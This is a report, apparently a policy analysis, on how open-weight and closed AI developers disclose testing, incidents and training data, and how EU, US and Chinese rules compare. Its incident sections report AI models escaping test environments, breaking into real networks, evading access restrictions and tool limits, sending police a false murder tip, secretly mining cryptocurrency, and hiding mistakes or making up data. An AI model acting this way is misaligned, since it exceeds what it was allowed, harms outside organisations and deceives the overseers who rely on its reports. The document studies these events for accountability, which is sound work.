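For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad rating can stay out. CAICT therefore gives up one of the main advantages of open weights, which is that it could download and test many of these models without asking.

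### Outside access to closed models

Outsiders test closed models too, but the developer decides what they can use. When CAISI compared the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those of GLM-5.2, it used versions of the closed models without the filters on the public ones. A government institute may therefore learn more about a closed model's abilities than an independent researcher could, but only while the company cooperates.

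Companies can also set conditions on what testers publish. METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI removed something important, although the approval requirement doesn't mean that it did. Anyone can publish a report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, without Z.ai's approval.

Some official results on closed models become public, such as the UK AISI evaluation covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The US is more secretive. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the US government has a confidential framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them and received 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed the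 framework only "very partly".

Outsiders can often test how a closed model behaves by using it, without special access. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of harmful behaviour by AI agents on 14 models from six developers. Twelve were closed, and six of those came from Anthropic's competitors. Special access matters more for finding out what a model could do without its filters, or what it was like before release.

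Until its weights are published, an open-weight model is as closed to outside testers as any other model, and this is when test results could still stop the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted.

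In outside testers' simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot then released the weights, and it could point out that Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models.

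### Legal protection for testers

People who test closed models for dangerous behaviour may have to send requests that the provider's terms of use forbid. They could lose their accounts and might even be sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies offer a *safe harbour* to people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The companies would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for the testing.

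Someone who tests downloaded weights on their own computer has less need of either promise, because they have no account to lose and aren't accessing anyone else's machine. But the licence can still restrict their testing. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, forbids users to circumvent or remove its safety measures, which testers have to do to find out how dangerous the model would be if someone ignored the policy. DeepSeek avoided this problem with R1 by using the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits almost any use.

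The MIT licence covers the model but not DeepSeek's app or programming interface. Like those who test a closed model, researchers who test these services have no assurance that the developer will tolerate their work unless it offers a safe harbour. Testing the downloaded model is not a substitute, because the hosted service may have filters that the download lacks.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested two versions of Kimi K3. One was Moonshot's own service, with the model's reasoning and the provider's filter switched on. The other used the official weights on a third party's servers, with both switched off. These are two realistic ways of using the model, but if the versions behave differently, the comparison alone can't show whether the reasoning or the filter caused the difference.

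### What outside tests leave out

Outside tests usually come too late to affect the release of open weights, which the developer can't reverse. The GLM-5.3 dates below allow for Z.ai's two-week delay, and the GLM-5.2 dates come from NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

| Model | Weights public | Tester | Results published | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July (planned) | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | 4 days before |
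| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | CAISI | 17 September | About 20 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI | 17 July | 31 days |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Anthropic | 29 September | About 32 days |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | About 63 days |

A month is fast for a thorough evaluation, and late results can still warn users and influence the next model. But they can't lead to an open-weight model being withdrawn from use, as they sometimes do with a closed one. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

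Which models get tested also depends on who funds the testing. For the period since the government set up CAISI in its current form in June 2025, NIST lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but none that focuses on an American developer's model. That is understandable for an American agency concerned with Chinese technology, but the evaluations offer little to someone who wants to know about Amazon's or Nvidia's open-weight models.

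It may also affect how the agency presents its findings. CAISI announced in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", although low adoption isn't a flaw in a model. But CAISI also publishes favorable findings about Chinese models. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

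The tests also cover a narrow range of dangers. The UK's AISI, Irregular and Japan's institute all looked mainly at hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 about biology, but it graded only whether the model answered and how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. None of these testers reported anything like Anthropic's trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. An outside tester has less reason to pay for such a trial than the company that built the model.

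CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its trained safeguards in place, although the main advantage of having the weights is that testers can remove those safeguards. CAISI says its results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Testing can't reveal everything the developer knows. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering dangerous biology out of the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of it, and another in which a similar filter on gpt-oss didn't work. Researchers struggle to compare the cases and learn why the results differed because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

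Testers also cannot tell whether Z.ai knew before release that GLM-5.2 would help build exploits, or whether anyone has since used it to break into a real network.

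## How developers report incidents and misuse

If someone has used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 to break into a company's network, Z.ai probably doesn't know. If the attacker had used ChatGPT, OpenAI could have closed the account and published a report.

The leading closed developers seem to publish more about incidents than the large open-weight ones, partly because they can see more of how their models are used. This explains less than it might appear to, because the large open-weight developers also run their own services, and many of the incidents that closed developers reported in 2026 happened during their own tests.

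### Who can see an incident

Incident reports cover four different kinds of events. *Misuse* is when a user does something harmful with a model, such as running a propaganda campaign. A *security breach* is when someone gets into a company's systems or takes something valuable from them. An *unintended action* is something harmful or forbidden that a model does without being asked. *Harm to users* includes a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging self-harm.

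| What happened | Who can see it on the developer's own service | Who can see it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The developer | The user, and any company hosting the copy |
| Security breach | The company under attack | The company under attack |
| Unintended action | The developer and the customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Harm to a user | The user, people close to them, and the developer if it checks | The user, people close to them, and any company hosting the copy if it checks |

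Many businesses rent access to open-weight models from a cloud company instead of running them on their own computers. The cloud company can check requests for misuse, much as OpenAI does, but the company that trained the model learns the results only if the cloud company shares them.

Release strategy therefore matters most for misuse. It matters much less for unintended actions during development, because a company that plans to publish its weights still trains and tests the model on machines it controls. It can keep and search the same logs as a closed developer.

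Open-weight developers also observe a lot of ordinary use of their models. Wan and colleagues put Alibaba and DeepSeek in the same business category as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because each has a consumer app and sells access to its flagship model through its own API. Moonshot also runs Kimi K3 as a service. These companies could report what happens on their own services, even though they can't be expected to report on use of their models on other people's computers.

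### Partnership on AI's review

The broadest recent study of incident reporting is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Its researchers Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 organizations document what their models do after release.

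Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists the 13 developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral, Stability AI, IBM, Ai2 (which develops Olmo), and the large open-weight developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Pratt and Tanjaya looked at four practices, which they divided into 19 smaller processes. One of the four practices was reporting incidents and violations of the provider's policies.

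They rated the leading organizations' progress on that practice from 2025 to 2026 as "moderate" and the other organizations' progress as "limited". The leaders made more progress, rated "significant", in sharing information about how people use their models. These ratings compare leaders with everyone else, so they don't show whether closed developers as a group did better than open-weight ones.

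According to the review, providers report child sexual abuse material that people generate or upload, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Companies also voluntarily share some security incidents, publicly or privately, but often overlook wider harm to users and society. Security teams benefit from sharing because a rival's warning may help them stop the next attack, while a company that reports harm to its own users mostly gets bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit.

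Partnership on AI also found that the existing scientific and policy guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice, which reduces reporting. Pratt and Tanjaya explain why in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the earlier study on which the review builds. Many people use, adapt and build on an open model. App makers hold much of the information about its use, and privacy rules or competition may prevent them from sharing it. There is also no agreement on who should report what, so each organization can say the job belongs to another.

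For example, a software firm might fine-tune a Qwen model, run it on a cloud company's servers and sell the result to a hospital. If the model then gives a patient dangerous advice, Alibaba, which developed Qwen, may never hear about it. The hospital knows about the patient, the software firm knows how it changed the model, and the cloud company may have the logs.

The earlier study suggests several ways to learn more, including surveys, identifiers that make a model's output traceable, and pooled data from app makers. Alibaba could learn a fair amount about hospitals and software firms from these, but much less about criminals, who won't answer a survey and may remove an identifier if they can.

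Closed developers did not do well in that earlier study either. Pratt and Tanjaya found that these developers monitored their services for abuse, but found little evidence that any organization published summaries of the results.

### Procedures for handling incidents

The 2025 Stanford index has seven indicators on what it calls post-deployment monitoring. Combining the scores that Wan and colleagues give each company produces these averages:

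| Group | Monitoring score |
|---|---:|
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | 10% |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 57% |
| IBM, AI21 Labs | 86% |
| All 5 open-weight developers | 40% |
| All 8 closed developers | 45% |

IBM earned all seven points, Meta earned two, and Alibaba and DeepSeek earned none. The closed developers xAI and Midjourney also earned none. As with the Index's scores for risks, the result depends heavily on which companies are compared. Open-weight and closed developers score almost the same when all of them are included, but the large open-weight developers score far below the leading closed ones.

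The seven indicators measure whether a company discloses its procedures, not how many incidents occur. Only two are about disclosing incidents, one for security and one for misuse. A company could earn the other five points without ever describing an incident, because they cover rewards for people who find flaws, a process for reporting flaws, safe harbours for researchers, coordination with governments, and user feedback. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point because it explains the terms of its reward scheme more fully.

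Still, these scores are a fairer test of open-weight developers than a count of misuse reports would be, because a company can publish an address for reporting flaws or promise not to sue researchers without seeing anyone's chats. IBM and AI21 Labs scored well with open-weight flagship models, so releasing weights doesn't explain the zeros for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Misuse reports

OpenAI has published reports on misuse for more than two and a half years. Its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian influence campaign and an Iranian one. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.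 OpenAI banned the accounts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli think tank. The think tank's website was full of copied academic work and included an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. Much of this was publicly visible online, but OpenAI could also connect it to a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia.

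If the operators had run a downloaded Qwen model instead, Alibaba would have had no accounts to examine or ban. A social network or a journalist might still have uncovered the campaign without being able to tell which model wrote the posts. Misuse of open-weight models is therefore likely to be underreported even if their developers are honest.

Anthropic and Google publish similar reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets. Google's security researchers reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from several countries were using Gemini for tasks such as research, translation and coding.

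These reports give other companies and potential victims useful detail about how attackers work. They also tend to make the company look vigilant, since they usually describe someone it caught, so they are a weaker sign of candour than reports in which the company or its model is at fault.

Some misuse reports also serve a commercial purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people who extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models by manipulating them, probably to help train or improve another model. OpenAI traced the activity back to early July and published its account on 30 September. Moonshot would have little reason to write such a report about Kimi K3, because anyone who downloads the model can read its reasoning. Closed developers will have more incidents of this kind to report because they have more to protect.

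### Unintended actions

In 2026, closed developers also began publishing more reports about what their own models had done wrong. In July, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026), this led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that three Claude models had each got into a real organization's network. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

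Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across a further set of transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

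UK AISI, an outside tester, reported a separate case before Anthropic did. On 4 August it published its account of tests in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, alongside an independent report.

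OpenAI released six reports on 16 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes cases from training and evaluation in which models tried to hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

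These reports are better evidence of candour than the misuse reports because they embarrass the company that publishes them. Most are also about testing or training, and Alibaba and DeepSeek could search their own logs of that work, as Anthropic did.

### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

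The best-known case involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of the killer.

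The model sent this tip on 18 July. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, so it hadn't distracted any detectives. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had the transcript of this run, just as it had a record of the January break-in that it found in August. A developer can hold a complete record of an incident for months without knowing it happened. Hosting a model lets a developer notice misuse and unintended actions only if it looks for them, so a company that searches less will have fewer incidents to report.

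Anthropic says the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic didn't name the organizations. It says some of them asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but they leave the public dependent on the organizations for a second account, such as the one the police provided in Philadelphia.

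### Harm to users

Developers say the least about harm to the people who use their models. OpenAI is a partial exception. Wan and colleagues note that it discloses significantly more than Anthropic about how its models affect mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many distressed people use ChatGPT and doesn't show how often the chatbot made things worse, but most incident reports don't estimate how common a problem is at all.

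Only a company with access to users' chats could have produced this estimate. DeepSeek and Alibaba could make a similar one for their own apps, but not for downloaded copies of their models, where the first sign of harm may be a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit.

### What open-weight developers have reported

Open-weight developers have publicly reported some incidents. Around the start of 2026, a team at Alibaba described one in a technical paper about an AI agent called ROME. Alibaba's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the servers where the team was training the agent. The team found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either.

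This is as embarrassing as most of what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later that year, and Alibaba's researchers published it several months earlier. It clearly shows that at least one open-weight developer has reported its model's bad behaviour. However, the account is a short part of a long paper on training agents, where a security team or a regulator could easily miss it. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs as separate reports, which are much easier to find.

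In January 2025 DeepSeek announced that its service was under large-scale attack and that it would limit new registrations. This is weak evidence of openness, because users trying to sign up would have noticed the problem anyway. In the same week the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open to the internet. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch, and Wiz told the public.

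There may well be other examples, especially in Chinese. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searching for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but still warn that some of the gap between American and other companies may come from relying on English searches. The evidence supports the claim that the large open-weight developers' incident reports are fewer or harder to find, but not that these developers publish none.

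### What a higher count means

A company may have more published incidents than its rivals because it is more candid, has worse models or has more users, and the count alone can't show which.

The amount of use is the easiest of these to underestimate. If one conversation in a million involves serious misuse, a service with a billion conversations a month would have a thousand cases, and one with ten million would have ten. If the larger service published fifty of its cases and the smaller one published all ten, the larger one could look far worse, and the smaller one would be more open.

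The number of reported incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches for them. Anthropic's total rose from three break-ins to four between July and September because the company searched more transcripts, and the fourth had happened before it published the first three. OpenAI's new reporting process may likewise produce more reports without any change in how its models behave. Better monitoring can also lower the number by preventing incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system designed to detect when a model tries to escape from a test, block the action and alert a person.

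Sometimes a developer reports more incidents because it has had more. A model that can hack into a real network can do damage in a badly isolated test that a weaker model could not. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so their developers may have had fewer serious incidents to find so far. This explanation is weaker for models with strong hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3.

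Public incident databases have the same problem. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate OECD tracker has recently averaged more than 300 a month. The OECD tracker records about as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year, so the totals must depend heavily on what each one counts.

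Incident reports are easier to compare when they include the number of cases the company checked. Anthropic found three break-ins among about 141,000 test runs, while AISI saw Claude Mythos 5 overstep in 9 of 43 runs. The second rate is thousands of times higher, but AISI was testing a single powerful model with internet access and counted a wider range of behaviour. Readers can see these differences because both organisations described their tests and gave the number of runs. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could publish the same information about their own tests and services without knowing anything about the people who download their models.

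## What laws and company policies require developers to disclose

The European Union, California, New York and China now require developers to report some information they might prefer to keep private, but the rules for training data and safety testing are very different. The EU and California require almost every developer to publish a summary of its training data. Their safety rules apply only to the most powerful models or the largest companies, and much of the safety information goes to a regulator instead of the public.

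### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since 2 August 2025. Article 53 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

1. keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and what it found, and give it to regulators on request
2. give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model
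3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training

A developer is exempt from the first two requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use it. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. DeepSeek's MIT licence allows this, but Meta's Llama licences restrict some companies and uses, so they probably don't qualify.

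The exemption removes the only parts of Article 53 that concern testing. A French start-up that keeps a mid-sized model closed must summarise its training data for the public, record its test results for regulators and explain the model's abilities and limits to business customers. If it releases the same model under the MIT licence, it does not have to write anything about its tests.

According to the law's preamble, the data summary is still required because releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data behind it. Releasing a model doesn't reveal the developer's safety tests either, so the same reasoning would support keeping the duty to disclose them.

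The exemption affects the public less than it affects regulators and customers, because even closed developers don't have to publish their test results. Under Article 53, both versions of the start-up would have to publish only the data summary. The exemption therefore can't directly explain why Anthropic publishes more safety results than Alibaba. It may have an indirect effect, since a company that has already written up its tests for a regulator can publish them with little extra work.

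### What the European summary contains

The European Commission published a template for the training data summary in July 2025. In it, a developer names the large public datasets it used and says whether it licensed other data. For pages it crawled itself, it lists the top 10% of website domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. The developer also names the AI models that produced its synthetic data.

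Developers report only the rough size of their training data in the template. For text, the highest of the three bands is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which Meta reports for Muse Spark. A developer would report the same band for a model trained on 11 trillion tokens as for one trained on 45 trillion.

Outsiders would learn more about data sources from a completed template than from most open-weight release documents. A large newspaper could find its website on the list, though the owner of a small blog probably couldn't. Nobody could use the summary to check whether test questions were in the training data.

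### When the exemption ends

The open-source exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of training tokens.

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and weaker model from Meta, uses all its parameters for every token, so its estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

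A capable model can therefore fall below the threshold if its developer trained it efficiently. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its abilities, and newer models may reach the threshold anyway. A model trained on 45 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, would reach it if the model used about 37 billion parameters to process each token.

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. They must also secure the models and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties apply to both open-weight and closed models, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish their test results.

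### Who signed the Code of Practice

A company can show that it meets these duties by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary European Commission document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, the developer of a systemic-risk model sends the AI Office a risk framework and a report on the model. It has to publish summaries of them only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which gives it considerable discretion to publish nothing. Any summaries it does publish may leave out sensitive details.

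Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha among the first signatories. Anthropic and Writer also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was on the first list. By August 2025, all three leading closed developers had signed, but none of the three large open-weight developers had. IBM and Mistral, which also release weights, did sign.

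Companies that didn't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they comply. Signing doesn't guarantee that a company will publish anything. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Mistral in June 2026, almost a year after Mistral signed. Mistral may have given one to the AI Office, or may not have had a model that required one.

### European enforcement so far

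The Commission couldn't punish developers that ignored the model rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The rules become enforceable a year later for models already on the market than for new ones. The later date is August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data regulator, the IDPC. The models already on the market include DeepSeek's R1, Llama 4, Claude 4 and the other flagship models in the latest Stanford index.

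The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on schedule, although the EU has delayed other parts of the Act. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the new powers, amendments moved the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Mätzler, whose law practice represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. The Office also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A company building on an exempt open-source model can't use that channel to demand technical documentation, because the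 model's developer doesn't have to provide any.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By November, the European Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

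Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking computing power is especially important because a developer that underestimates it could keep an exemption it shouldn't have.

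### California and New York

California has one law on training data and another on severe risks, and they cover very different groups of companies.

The data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022, free or paid. It has no exemption for small companies or open weights. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering 12 items, including the datasets' owners, approximate size and collection dates, and whether they include synthetic data.

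Developers must also state in the summary whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information. A company can answer "yes" to both without naming any authors or websites, so a writer can learn less from an AB 2013 summary than from one that follows the European template. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, which leaves enforcement to California's general law on unfair competition.

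SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

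These large companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results, and explains how much outsiders were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

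Other information goes only to the state. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public will get anonymized annual summaries of the incident reports starting in 2027.

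SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. Claude's false murder tip and the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency probably fall outside the definition, so the companies disclosed more in those cases than SB 53 would have required.

SB 53 has no open-source exemption, but its thresholds for computing power and revenue exclude most open-weight developers. By the estimate above, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about 3% of the computing power needed to meet the law's threshold. Meta and Amazon easily exceed the revenue threshold, so whether the law covers them depends on how much computing power they have used. The law therefore mainly requires the largest American developers to publish safety information, and most of them keep their best models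 closed.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to be closer to SB 53 and moved its start date to 1 January 2027. From then on, large frontier developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them.

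### China regulates the service

China's main rules on generative AI, which date from August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must assess the services' security and file details with the government. If regulators ask, a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data and how people labelled it, but the rules don't require it to tell the public.

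The public mainly sees lists of approved services, which show that a service passed but not what the tests found. MEXC reports that 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms were listed by April 2025, and that regulators often give little explanation to companies they reject.

These rules also have no equivalent of the European and Californian thresholds. A model's ability to help design a weapon doesn't trigger extra tests. A company that only publishes weights doesn't have to file, because it isn't running a public service. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run services, so they have to file, but their filings cover the services and not the downloadable weights.

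*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes China's rules for hosted services as unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. Webster argues that the government wants both open models and control, and has not decided how to balance them. It could stop companies from releasing weights, so the fact that it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 suggests that officials accepted the risk. They don't have to publish their reasons.

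The rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Developers covered | What they must publish | What goes to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | General-purpose model developers | Training-data summary | Technical documentation, on request, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| EU, systemic-risk rules | Developers of the most powerful models, open or closed | Nothing beyond the data summary | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
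| California, AB 2013 | Almost all generative AI developers | Training-data summary | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Risk framework and transparency reports | Incidents and risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety framework | Incidents |
| China, 2023 rules | Public AI services | Nothing about data or test results | Security assessment, and data details on request |

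A mid-sized open-weight developer could comply with every rule described here by publishing two data summaries and no safety results. If laws were the only influence on disclosure, the result would look something like the popular claim that open-weight developers disclose more about training data and less about safety testing, but mostly because the safety rules exclude smaller companies. A closed developer of the same size would have the same disclosure obligations.

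### What developers have published

Europe has no central register of training-data summaries, so readers have to look for them company by company. The Swiss project Apertus published one with its first model, along with documents on the Code of Practice. This took little extra work because it had already released the data. Meta's summary for Muse Spark is a more informative test of the law because Meta keeps that model closed.

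To comply with AB 2013, OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements that describe their training data mostly in broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and user data. xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The short statements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a company can comply without disclosing much.

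DeepSeek has a similar document, which it calls an explanation of the "basic principles and training methods" of its models. The company says it trains mainly on public information from the internet and data from third parties. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document came out while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry, and that it also warns users about false answers and misuse.

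The DeepSeek statements about "public data" and "licensed data" that Stanford CRFM quotes name no dataset, website or supplier. They would answer some of California's 12 questions but give far less detail than the European template requires. On this evidence, DeepSeek's public account of its sources is about as vague as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Most risk frameworks began as voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced commitments that encouraged companies to identify dangerous capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reached them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) agreed to the commitments, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

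By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had all published safety frameworks. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia release model weights, so some open-weight developers publish frameworks too. Among open-weight developers, the difference is mainly between American companies, which tend to have frameworks, and others. Mistral had not published one, although it had promised to at the AI summit in Seoul.

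The frameworks vary a lot in how specific they are. Meta says in its 2025 version that it will not release a model it rates as "high" risk and will stop developing one it rates as "critical", but it describes those levels in words. xAI's August 2025 version includes numerical targets, though these aren't necessarily strict. One was for a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying.

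SB 53 gives such wording legal consequences by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording was ambiguous. Companies that fear such complaints may write vaguer frameworks.

### DeepSeek's policy

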